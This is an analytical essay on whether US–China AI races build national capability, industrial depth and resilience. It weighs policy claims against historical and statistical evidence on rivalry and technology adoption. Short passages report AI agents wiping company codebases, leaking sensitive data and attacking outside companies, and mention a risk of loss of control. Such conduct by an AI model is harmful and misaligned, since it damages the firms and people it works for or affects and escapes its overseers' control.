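# Whether competitive AI races build national capability and resilience

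## What an AI race is and what it is said to build

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human judgement, such as writing, programming, translation and the analysis of scientific data. A small number of firms, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems. Since the mid-2010s politicians, military officials and executives have described this work as a race, above all between the United States and China, but also between firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many of them also claim that racing raises a country's technical ability, gives it new industries and helps it withstand attacks and accidents. Governments act on this claim when they subsidise data centres, restrict chip exports or withdraw safety rules.

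### Race, arms race and competition

A race is a contest in which being first, or ahead, counts as the prize, so speed itself has value, as when two expeditions try to be first up an unclimbed peak. Competition is rivalry in which several parties can gain at once and nobody assumes a finish line, as among bakeries in one town. In an arms race, states enlarge or improve their weapons in response to one another, and each judges its safety by the gap between their arsenals. An arms race has no finish line, since each side can always add more weapons, but one side's gain counts as the other's loss and neither dares to stop alone.

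Two firms that release rival AI models in the same month are competing, but customers can buy either or both, and both firms can earn money. The competition would become a race if the first firm past some threshold could shut the others out. This could happen through network effects, which make a product more useful to each customer as others join, or through an AI system that improved itself faster than any rival could follow. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) see few network effects in AI products and observe that the laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month. Managers who expect a threshold will still hurry, so firms can behave as if they were in a race even when none of them can shut the others out.

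Chip purchases by two states are harder to classify, because the same chip can be used in a hospital or a missile battery. Two governments that buy chips for universities and commercial data centres are in ordinary competition, as long as the factories can supply both. If each buys for its armed forces because the other has done so, they are in an arms race. In practice the uses mix, and at least seven Chinese university laboratories that support the armed forces have sought advanced chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. A government that gives up sales in this way cares about its position relative to its rival as well as its own income, so the trade in chips is no longer ordinary competition.

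A country that adopts AI without building it is not in the race for the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given date and the work of building them. Its banks and hospitals rent foreign models and gain from each improvement, whoever makes it. The country competes instead in the markets where its own firms sell. Many governments dislike this dependence on foreign models. Nvidia has encouraged them with the phrase "sovereign AI", meaning a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. The research group AI Now Institute points out in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that Nvidia gains customers this way. The European Commission has announced a €20 billion initiative for "gigafactories" that would house 100,000 AI chips.

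### What the race is meant to strengthen

National capability is what a country can do with AI in its economy, science, government and armed forces. Industrial depth is the suppliers, skills, plants, energy and know-how that let a country make and improve a technology over time. Resilience is a society's ability to absorb a failure or attack, keep working, recover and adapt. Speeches about the race tend to lump all three together as "strength" or "dominance", but one can increase while another declines.

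The United States has capability without depth in humanoid robots. US firms have made many of the biggest advances. However, China controls about 80 percent of the supply of several essential parts, including rare-earth magnets and the actuators that move the robots' joints, according to experts cited by The Straits Times. Chinese export restrictions on magnets have already affected Tesla's Optimus robot project.

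Capability can also rise while resilience falls. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the RAND scientist Jackson (2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter of them made at least moderate use of AI agents, systems that act on their own, but only one in five had a mature model for governing such agents. The results he lists so far are agents that wiped company codebases, AI-assisted code changes that disrupted a commercial platform, and leaks of sensitive data. A firm that hands work to agents can do more in a day, but its operations then depend on a component that may fail in unforeseen ways. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack in time or capacity, no matter how good the safety devices are.

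Resilience can also rise while measured output gets worse. A power company that keeps spare transformers, and staff who can run the grid by hand, becomes more resilient, but it passes on the cost in its prices and does worse by most measures of output.

What a country gains from AI also depends on what kind of technology AI is. Many economists class it as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term its standard meaning in a 1995 article, as a technology that most sectors can use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. Electric motors, for example, improved for decades, and factory owners got the full benefit only after redesigning their buildings around them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also argued that the makers and users of such a technology both invest too little, because each captures only part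 of the gain that its work creates for the other. Economists call the rest a spillover, a benefit that reaches people or firms who did not pay for it.

A government that spends heavily on frontier AI may correct the shortfall among developers but not the one among users. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, sectors and public services, needs its own investment. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong kind of AI race.

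### Five races

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre, of RAND, argued in *The Real AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that the United States is in several contests with China at once. In their summary, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they list five and name the American weakness in each. Jackson calls these a pentathlon, which he credits to Kahl, Mitre and Joel Predd, another RAND researcher.

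Most people who talk about an AI race mean the technology race. Its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. Kahl and Mitre thought the United States had a narrow lead, but a fragile one, because China's top models were only months behind and federal research money was at risk.

In the military race, countries compete to turn AI into an advantage in intelligence, decision-making and weapons. American agencies lacked early access to the latest models, and their procurement was slow. China's policy of civil-military fusion, under which the state requires commercial technology to be shared with the armed forces, looked like a structural advantage to Kahl and Mitre.

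Economic adoption covers factories, logistics, health care and finance. China leads the world in installing industrial robots and has "dark factories" that run around the clock without workers. The Chinese government sees automation as an answer to an ageing workforce, whereas in the United States the prospect of mass unemployment could cause instability.

The contest for the world market is over whose chips, data centres, data and technical standards other countries will use. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar, defined winning as 80 percent of the world using American technology and losing as 80 percent using China's. Private American investment goes mostly to wealthy partners, while China offers the rest of the world cheaper systems that are "good enough".

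The last contest is the "race to the bottom", which Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid. In a hurry, each side is tempted to cut corners on safety, which makes misuse, accidental military escalation or loss of control more likely. Kahl and Mitre recommend crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with Beijing, such as sharing information on AI incidents.

Few of the five are races in the strict sense. Only the pursuit of AGI has anything like a finish line, and only for those who believe AGI has a threshold. The military contest is an arms race. Economic adoption is competition, but a Chinese hospital that reads scans faster takes nothing from an American one. Sacks measures the world market by share, so one side's gain there is the other's loss. Avoiding disaster is a shared task, and both countries can fail at it.

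Jackson concludes from the list that whoever reaches advanced AI first will receive benefits over many years rather than a prize all at once, and will also suffer harm from accidents and misuse. The outcome depends on the net total over time, so a country that arrives later but manages the harm better could overtake the first. His hypothetical scenarios assume large benefits and vary only the harm, so they show that this could happen, not that it is likely.

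In early October 2026 the United States was ahead in computing power and much less clearly ahead elsewhere. In another Foreign Affairs essay, Kahl put American companies' share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 percent and Chinese companies' share at around 10 percent. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years. The American companies later raised their figure. The two countries' models were closer. In January Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment estimated, in PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI*, that a Chinese company takes six to 18 months to match the best new American model. Since then the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI has released Kimi K3, which, according to The Straits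 Times, almost matched the leading American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally, and Beijing rejects the allegation. Chinese companies were ahead in the commercial use of humanoid robots. In late September, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside companies, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, though neither government wanted to slow down.

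### The case for racing, as its holders put it

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the fullest official version of the argument. President Trump's epigraph calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction describes a country "in a race to achieve global dominance" and promises that victory will bring human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The plan's three pillars are accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. It compares the task with the space race, which America won.

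Other officials have stressed speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI into a range of military systems, reasoning that "speed wins" and that imperfect control of AI was a smaller risk than slowness. The view has support in both parties. The Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". The consultancy American Global Strategies, in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, expects the outcome to depend on who can "innovate and drive global adoption fastest".

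Trump gave the shortest version of the case for an AI race in September 2026, just after executives including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slower pace and more government oversight. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports his reply that the only "guardrail" AI needs is a strong and smart president. Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes him saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and includes his plea not to kill the golden goose. The metaphor implies that the industry already produces wealth because the country is ahead, and that restraint would stop it from doing so.

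A short White House page, *Lead the World in SI*, comes closest among official texts to a theory of how racing builds a country (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). In it, the administration credits federal support, fewer rules and secure domestic supply chains with outpacing rivals and "strengthening economic and national security at the same time". The administration also praises competition, and treats rivalry with China and rivalry among American firms as parts of one policy, without suggesting that they could conflict.

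Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska apply the argument to society as a whole in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They recall that American computing grew out of military and state projects, and complain that the software industry later used its talent for advertising, shopping and entertainment. They argue that engineers have a duty to help defend the country, and that adversaries will not wait while democracies debate whether to build AI weapons. They expect a common national effort to produce better technology and restore a sense of shared purpose. Palantir sells software to armed forces, and Karp told investors in early 2025 that "we are dedicating our company to the service of the West".

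This material contains two claims about what an AI race achieves. The first is that the winner takes everything. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how Biden officials came to believe, after the release of ChatGPT, that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The second claim, which is more modest and easier to examine, is that racing makes a country stronger through the plants it builds, the people it trains and the habits it acquires, whether or not anybody wins.

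### The reply that the race is partly rhetoric

Critics answer that "race" is partly rhetoric, and that the people who use it profit from it. *US-China AI Race* (2023), from the AI Now Institute, collects examples. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a photographer captured, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security dangers of four antitrust bills. Former defence officials followed with a similarly worded letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that were linked to large technology companies or received money from them. In its later work, the institute argues that talk of a race now wins firms subsidies and favourable export policy as well as relief from rules.

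The record is damaging, but it concerns motives. A company can have selfish reasons for saying something true, and Zuckerberg's notes don't show whether a smaller Facebook would have helped Chinese firms. The institute's more telling finding is that companies cited the contest with China as a reason to allow less competition at home. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and which took the Chinese challenge very seriously, had called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness. President Biden's 2021 order on competition also rejected "the tolerance of domestic monopolization" as an answer to foreign monopolies. China, meanwhile, was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own champions, Alibaba and Tencent.

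Arbel and Tokson argue against the idea that AI development is a race. They write that the Moon race ended with a flag on the Moon and that AI has no such moment. Knowledge also spreads to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version within four months. On this account, a leader who speeds up may speed up its competitors too. Arbel and Tokson allow exceptions such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest chips, where leads have lasted decades because they depend on tacit manufacturing skill and enormous capital.

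They add that the race metaphor can be self-fulfilling. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds in kind, which leaves both less secure. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, had argued more narrowly in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to superintelligence, and that an American policy that assumed it was could start such a race. According to Brookings, some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, but policymakers and most of the industry are more interested in efficient models and wide adoption, which partly fits his argument.

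All this counts heavily against the belief that one country can win for good, but much less against the modest claim. Arbel and Tokson themselves consider an American lead "worth having", and they think keeping one may depend on chip design, advanced lithography, data centres and power generation. Whether rivalry produces that industrial depth remains open.

### Six premises and the counterfactual test

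The claim that racing strengthens a country depends on six premises, and the evidence for them comes from different places.

1. A rival makes states and societies act. Fear of a foreign power frees budgets, shortens procedures and draws talented people into work that ordinary politics would not have supported.
2. Rivalry between firms yields more and better innovation. This can hold with no foreign enemy in sight.
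3. What a country builds for the race leaves lasting industry. Power lines, factories and trained workers stay useful after the contest cools or the first generation of equipment wears out.
4. Frontier capability spreads through the economy. Without diffusion a country may own the best models and be no more productive for it.
5. The gains stay with the country that raced, and rivals do not copy them at a fraction of the cost.
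6. Competition makes society better at withstanding failure, because it produces alternative suppliers, practice under pressure and tools for defence.

Not everyone who favours racing needs all six premises. Premises 1, 2 and 4 alone could be enough for a gain in national capability, even if the data centres were worthless in ten years. The premises can also conflict. Whatever helps a technique spread among domestic firms, such as published papers, mobile staff and cheap access, also helps it spread abroad, so success on premise 4 can undermine premise 5. Shielding an industry from antitrust law to help it compete with foreign rivals may satisfy premise 1 at the expense of premise 2.

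Each premise also requires a comparison with what would have happened without the race. Suppose a firm opens a data centre in 2027 after a government, citing China, has sped up its permit and paid a fifth of the cost. If the firm would have built it in 2029 anyway, the race has contributed two years of earlier use, minus the subsidy and whatever the electricians, transformers and public money would otherwise have done in those two years. Ministers will still present the whole building as a product of the race. If the firm would never have built it, the race did produce the whole building, but the subsidy and the other uses of those resources must still be subtracted.

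People who disagree about racing often compare it with different alternatives. Its defenders tend to compare it with stagnation or Chinese dominance. Arbel and Tokson compare it with normal competition, under which, they argue, development would not stall and firms would have more time to test what they release. The same data centre can look like a national achievement when compared with stagnation or Chinese dominance, and like a costly way to save two years when compared with normal competition.

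## Whether a foreign rival makes a state and its society act

The first premise is that a foreign rival gets a country to do what its ordinary politics would not allow. Economic historians have a good account of what normally holds a country back, and political scientists have tested whether pressure from abroad overcomes it. Most of their evidence concerns railways, guns and telephones, so anyone who applies it to AI has to allow for the differences.

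### Why new technology meets resistance at home

A new technology can make a country richer on average and still ruin some of its people. The economic historian Joel Mokyr points out that people whose machinery, skills and buildings suit the old method have good reason to resist the new one. They cannot beat it in the market, so they ask the government for import restrictions, monopolies, the right to sue, or safety standards that the newcomer cannot meet. The newcomer argues from a weak position because its promised benefits are uncertain and the incumbents already have money and votes. Railway promoters met this resistance in the nineteenth century, and ride-hailing firms in the twenty-first.

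Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbies account for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. They also cite the historian Donald Cardwell's observation that no nation has stayed very creative for more than a short time. Mokyr attributes this to the winners from one wave of technology becoming the incumbents who block the next.

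The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor argues in *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) that a state innovates when threats from abroad outweigh tensions at home, a condition he calls "creative insecurity". Supporting a new technology loses a government political support, because it takes money from some groups and markets from others. A government that fears a foreign army, or fears being unable to pay for imported fuel and weapons, accepts that loss. One that is more afraid of its own landowners, unions or regions placates them, often by protecting them from change. A country in great danger from abroad may therefore do very little to innovate if its rulers feel in greater danger at home.

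Taylor goes as far as to write that "competition causes innovation, not [domestic] institutions or policies". His theory can explain why countries with quite different institutions have reached the technological frontier. Its weakness is that nobody can measure the two fears in advance, and it is tempting to conclude from a country's success that the fear of foreign threats must have been greater.

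Joseph Stalin used the same reasoning in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. The state acted, but forced industrialisation went together with the collectivisation of farming and a famine that killed millions of people. Measures of industrial output do not include those deaths.

### Two centuries of adoption

Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist at The Economist, tested the idea statistically. They ask why, in some periods, many countries adopt many technologies faster at the same time, rather than why one country adopts technology faster than another.

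In the model, a government decides how strongly to support a new technology. Firms that would lose by it and consumers who would gain both offer the government support in return for the policy they want. The government knows that it may fall into a dispute with another state of unknown strength. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down, and if they are close in strength, both escalate and suffer losses. Technology makes a country stronger. When possible opponents are all of similar strength, a small gain lets the country overtake many of them, so it is very valuable. When their strengths are spread far apart, the same gain changes the outcome against only a few. The firms also suffer if their country loses, so they lobby less hard against new technology when states are closely matched.

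Milner and Solstad tested this on twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. The technologies include railways, ships, telegrams, telephones, tractors, cars, electricity, computers and cash machines. For each country and year, they measured growth in units per head, such as kilometres of track or number of telephones. A series stops when the leading user starts to abandon the technology, so a country that sends fewer telegrams after getting telephones does not count as falling behind. They added some 16,000 observations to an older dataset by Comin and Hobijn, for a total of more than 90,000.

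They measured power by each state's share of the world total in six things: population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. A standard formula turns the average shares into one number for the whole world:

concentration = √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here s is a state's share and n is the number of states. The result is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. If four states have a quarter each, the squared shares add up to 0.25 and concentration is 0. If one of the four has 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, the squares add up to 0.52 and concentration is 0.6. The real figure moved between 0.22 and 0.42 over the two centuries.

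Countries adopted technology faster when concentration was lower. A fall of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, raised the growth of technology use by almost a third, from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. After twenty years at the higher rate, a country would have about three times as many telephones or tractors per head as at the start, compared with 2.3 times at the lower rate. Equivalent shifts in democracy, civil war or war between states had smaller effects.

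Causation could run the other way, since states that adopt technology quickly also become stronger. Milner and Solstad checked this with a Granger test, which shows whether the past of one series helps to predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Past changes in concentration helped to predict adoption, whether the test went back one year or four, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. As they acknowledge, this establishes order in time, not causation. Some other change that first shifted the balance of power and later sped up adoption would produce the same result.

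Another difficulty is that the two measures overlap, because a country that builds steel mills and power stations raises both its technology use and its measured power. When Milner and Solstad took steel and energy out of the power index, the effect became slightly larger. They also recalculated concentration for each country using only the other countries' data, and got much the same result.

The small number of separate events is a harder problem. Concentration has one value a year for the whole world, so the 82,567 observations in the main equation contain fewer than 190 different values of it, and these change slowly. Two centuries contain only a few big shifts in the balance of power. One check in Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix* also gives a weaker result than the rest. It replaces the index with a count of the alliances among great powers that could command at least half of those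 powers' resources. In the worldwide yearly data, this count has no measurable link to adoption once the equation includes the average level of democracy, though the share of power held by the top four states keeps its link.

Sweden's first railways show how a foreign threat can move a parliament to act. The Riksdag had rejected state funding for more than a quarter of a century, and Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen had twice failed to build with private capital. Opponents warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the parliamentary session that opened in November turned to foreign affairs. Soon the state was paying for trunk lines. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and a naval engineering colonel, Nils Ericson, was put in charge of planning. By the early 1870s the state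 was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on railways. The military use of railways had been known for some time, so a new discovery does not explain why the Riksdag changed its mind.

Sweden is a good case for creative insecurity, although it was not itself under attack. The case fits the statistics less well. Concentration fell by a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which on the main estimate would add less than half a percentage point a year to adoption. The shock of the war probably influenced the Riksdag more than the gradual change in the balance of power did.

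These findings are about adoption, the use of technologies already invented, usually in another country. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the pace at which their twenty technologies were invented. The best statistical evidence for the first premise therefore does not support the claim that rivalry speeds up invention. A minister could fairly cite it to support a programme to get AI into hospitals and small firms, but not to support subsidies for a frontier laboratory.

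It also doesn't show that the country with the rival does better than its neighbours, because adoption speeds up in many countries at once. Milner and Solstad included a measure of local threat, based on the military spending of neighbours and great powers. A typical increase in local threat is associated with faster adoption, but by at most about a third of a percentage point a year.

The Cold War, the closest parallel to the present contest between the United States and China, also fits the premise poorly. States adopted technology 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly in those years than the other factors in the equation predict. Milner and Solstad suggest that two dominant powers find it easier to keep technology from everyone else, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. They add that their theory may fit less well where a few states control the supply of a technology,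 such as the machines that make computer chips. They also conclude that states adopt technology faster when power is more evenly spread. If the United States achieved the unchallenged dominance that the White House wants, the pressure that is supposed to keep governments active would ease, in America as well as abroad.

### When a contest improves technology

Milner and Solstad studied how technology spreads. The economic historian Philip Hoffman studied how it improves, and he also found that rivals must be closely matched. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) he asks why Europeans became so much better with gunpowder weapons than the Chinese, who had invented gunpowder. He argues that European rulers were competing in a tournament, a repeated contest in which each spends money for a chance of winning a prize. The prize for kings was territory, trade and glory, while their subjects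 bore much of the cost. The more the rulers spent on guns, ships and fortresses, the more their officers and gunsmiths learned by using them, and the losers copied the winners before the next war.

A simplified version shows how the contest works. Two rulers compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses an amount of effort, x for the first and y for the second, and each one's chance of winning is his share of the total effort. If a unit of effort costs the first ruler a and the second ruler b, the first expects to gain

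100 · x / (x + y) − a · x

Each side adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly what that unit costs. If x and y are the two sides' efforts and a and b are their costs per unit, this happens when 100y / (x + y)² = a for the first side and 100x / (x + y)² = b for the second. Adding the two equations gives a total effort of 100 / (a + b), so total effort falls when either side's costs rise.

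| | Unit costs 1 and 1 | Unit costs 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 50 | 25 |
| Effort of each side | 25 and 25 | 18.75 and 6.25 |
| Spending of each side | 25 and 25 | 18.75 and 18.75 |
| Chance of winning | 50% and 50% | 75% and 25% |
| Expected gain after spending | 25 and 25 | 56.25 and 6.25 |

With equal costs, each ruler spends 25, so together they use up half the prize. Both would be better off if they agreed to spend equally less, because their chances would stay the same, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. If the second ruler's costs triple, total effort falls by half. He now spends 18.75 for a one-in-four chance of winning and gains 6.25 on average. Suppose each ruler must also first pay 10 for an army and a navy to take part. Equal rulers still enter, and each gains 15 on average. The ruler with tripled costs would lose 3.75 on average by entering,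 so he stays out. The stronger ruler then wins with hardly any effort, and both the fighting and the improvement of weapons stop.

Hoffman derives four conditions from his fuller model. Wars must be frequent. Rulers must spend heavily on them, which requires a valuable prize and revenue that is politically easy to raise. They must spend the money on the new technology rather than on older ways of fighting. And they must be able to adopt innovations easily, including those of their enemies. Europe met all four for centuries. China was usually one large empire with no equal nearby, and its most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of little use. Japan improved its firearms quickly while its warlords fought one another, and far more slowly after the Tokugawa shoguns had united the country. In eighteenth-century India war was frequent, but rulers found it politically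 difficult to raise revenue, so the fighting improved their weapons less.

This is a problem for a government that wants both an AI race and a decisive lead. Restrictions on chip exports are meant to raise the rival's costs. In the example, tripling those costs raises the leader's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent and cuts the leader's own effort by a quarter. Supporters of the controls may accept this, since their aim is to win, but they cannot count on the rivalry to drive progress at the old pace. The example leaves out a lot, most importantly that AI companies earn money from customers whoever is ahead, and that a country cut off from foreign chips may learn to make its own.

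Hoffman's argument also depends on copying. European rulers improved faster at war because each could adopt the others' inventions, and secrecy between rivals removes that advantage. The prize in his account went to kings, and Europe's improvement at war does not show that Europeans were better off while the wars went on. In his model, the resources spent on war are a cost.

### Wars that left debts

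The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote of Europe that "war made the state, and the state made war." Rulers who needed armies had to count, tax and administer their people, and the offices they set up to do this lasted. The sociologist Miguel Angel Centeno tested this idea on Latin America in *Blood and Debt* (2002). Latin American countries fought long wars of independence and then several serious wars with one another, but they did not develop strong states as a result.

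Much of Centeno's explanation is that Latin American governments could pay for war without taxing their own citizens, through customs duties, foreign loans and printing money. Their wars left them with debts and inflation rather than the tax office a European ruler might have gained. Chile is the most telling example because it won its war, the War of the Pacific (1879–1883). It took the nitrate deserts of Peru and Bolivia, and the export duties on nitrates then let its government rely less on taxes at home.

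The other part of his explanation resembles Taylor's balance of fears. Wealthy families in many of these countries were divided by region and faced large populations of Indians, slaves or former slaves whom they did not want to arm. In occupied Peru, some landowners came to fear the peasants who were fighting the Chileans more than they feared the Chileans. The wars also came before most of these governments had officials who could turn an emergency into lasting administration. Paraguay came nearest to total war, against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in the 1860s. It lost a very large part of its population, and its state collapsed.

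Centeno's argument about how states pay for a contest is still relevant to the United States and China today, though both differ greatly from nineteenth-century Peru and already tax and administer effectively. A government can respond to a rival by borrowing, or by leaving the work to companies and granting them exemptions. Neither requires it to build much competence of its own, so a rival may leave a state with more obligations and about the same abilities as before.

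### Sputnik and the schools

The standard example of a foreign rival changing a whole society is the American response to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans had assumed that they were ahead in technology. Congress responded with the National Defense Education Act, which President Eisenhower signed in September 1958. The Act offered students low-interest loans and forgave part of the debt for those who became teachers. It also paid for graduate fellowships, for school equipment in science, mathematics and modern languages, and for language centres at universities. The federal government separately funded the space programme and, later, the Moon landing.

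The Act is strong evidence for the premise because of the resistance it overcame. Bills for general federal aid to schools had repeatedly failed. Southern members feared that the money would bring desegregation, Protestants and Catholics disagreed over aid to church schools, and conservatives objected to federal control. Sputnik got a bill past all these objections, and the words "national defense" were put in its title to help it pass. But the two Alabama Democrats who sponsored it, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had wanted federal help for students before Sputnik. By the test applied to the data centre in the previous section, the rivalry explains the votes and the timing, and perhaps the emphasis on science, but the plan already existed. The House also removed the scholarships and left loans in their place, so the emergency did not end all opposition.

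The number of doctorates that American universities awarded each year roughly tripled between 1958 and 1970. Enrolment in modern languages at high schools also rose, and the Act's loans reached students who might not have gone to college without them. But universities were also growing because more young people were finishing high school, the first of the baby boom generation reached college age in the mid-1960s, and federal research grants were paying for laboratories and assistants. These totals alone therefore don't show how many of the new chemists and linguists owed their training to the Act. It is reasonable to credit the Act with some of them, and with setting a precedent for the much larger federal student aid of 1965.

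The Cold War also damaged the capability it was meant to build. In 1947 President Truman set up a loyalty programme that screened millions of federal employees, and dismissals were often based on past memberships or friendships. Congressional committees and state legislatures extended the investigations to universities. In 1954 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, lost his security clearance.

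The most damaging case may have been that of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology and a co-founder of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. US authorities revoked his clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist ties and kept him under restriction for five years. He left for China in 1955 and became the leading figure in its missile programme. The US measures against him thus led a rival to gain his knowledge, as the United States had feared.

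Congress wrote the same suspicion into the National Defense Education Act. Students seeking a loan had to swear that they did not believe in or support any organisation that sought to overthrow the government. Harvard and Yale withdrew from the loan programme in protest, but Congress did not drop the requirement until 1962. More recently, scientists of Chinese descent complained of similar treatment under the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. This matters for AI because American laboratories employ many researchers from China. In The Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, lists their recruitment among American strengths.

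### What successful rivals had in common

Sputnik is one case, and people who like the idea of a race tend to choose it. The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr led a broader study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's unit for long-term comparison with rivals. As Mazarr (2022), in *The Sources of Societal Competitiveness*, explains, his team spent 15 months on comparative histories of the rise and fall of nations, case studies of individual countries, and hundreds of empirical studies on narrower questions. From these they drew seven traits that go with success in long rivalries:

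- national ambition and will
- a unified national identity
- shared opportunity, so that people can contribute whatever their group
- an active state, which creates the conditions for success without running everything
- effective institutions
- a society that learns and adapts
- diversity and pluralism, including several overlapping sources of authority

A foreign rival is not on the list. A rival could plausibly strengthen the first two traits, and Mazarr's team found no dominant power that had risen and stayed dynamic without some form of ambition. A rival's effect on the other traits is less certain. Mazarr counts recruiting talented people from abroad as part of shared opportunity, and the United States gave up such a recruit in Qian. A security scare soon restricts open debate and the public sharing of knowledge, which he puts under learning. The team also found that each trait can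 do harm in excess, and that the advantage comes from most or all of the seven working together. A country that answered a rival with more ambition and less openness might end up no stronger.

Mazarr describes the study as the start of a debate. He claims a consistent pattern across many kinds of evidence, which is weaker than a measured effect. Historians who know that Britain rose and the Ottoman Empire fell will tend to find ambition in the first and fragmentation in the second. Several traits are also hard to tell apart from success itself. Effective institutions, for example, are partly what people mean by a successful country. The team judged the United States to be at greatest risk on ambition, unity, shared opportunity and learning, but did not compare it with China or any other rival, and called the findings partial and preliminary. *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* (Mazarr, Dale-Huang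 and Sargent, 2024) adds that nations gain an advantage by matching the economic, technological and social demands of their period. If so, what worked against the Soviet Union may not work now.

### Opinion on the race and on the data centre next door

If a rival could rouse American society today as Sputnik did, opinion polls ought to show some sign of it. Many Americans do believe their country is behind. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in late June, 36 percent said China is more advanced in AI, 12 percent said the United States is, and a third were not sure (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). That is a gloomier view than most specialists take.

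Support for racing is weaker. Only 43 percent of respondents called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, and 22 percent called it not too important or not at all important. The groups more likely to think China is ahead are also less likely to consider American leadership important. Among Democrats and those who lean towards them, 43 percent put China ahead and 34 percent considered American leadership very important. For Republicans the figures were 30 and 54 percent. Women and men differ in the same way. If fear of falling behind made people determined to catch up, the groups more likely to think China is ahead should care more about leadership. However, group averages cannot show whether the same individuals hold both views, and party loyalty probably explains part of the pattern, since President Trump often talks about the race. The gap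 between age groups is even larger. Leadership was very important to 56 percent of people over 65 but only 26 percent of those under 30, who will have to do much of the work of competing.

Americans have also become more uneasy about AI while the rivalry with China has grown. According to Pew figures reported by the survey company SSRS, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in the same month, up from 37 percent in 2021, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* summarizes a 2026 survey in 32 countries, in which Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their economy worse.

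Resistance is strongest where the race needs land and electricity. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant, a figure that has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. Half the opponents of data centres mentioned their use of resources, mostly water and energy, while two-thirds of supporters mentioned economic benefits, especially jobs. None of the reasons Gallup lists concerns China.

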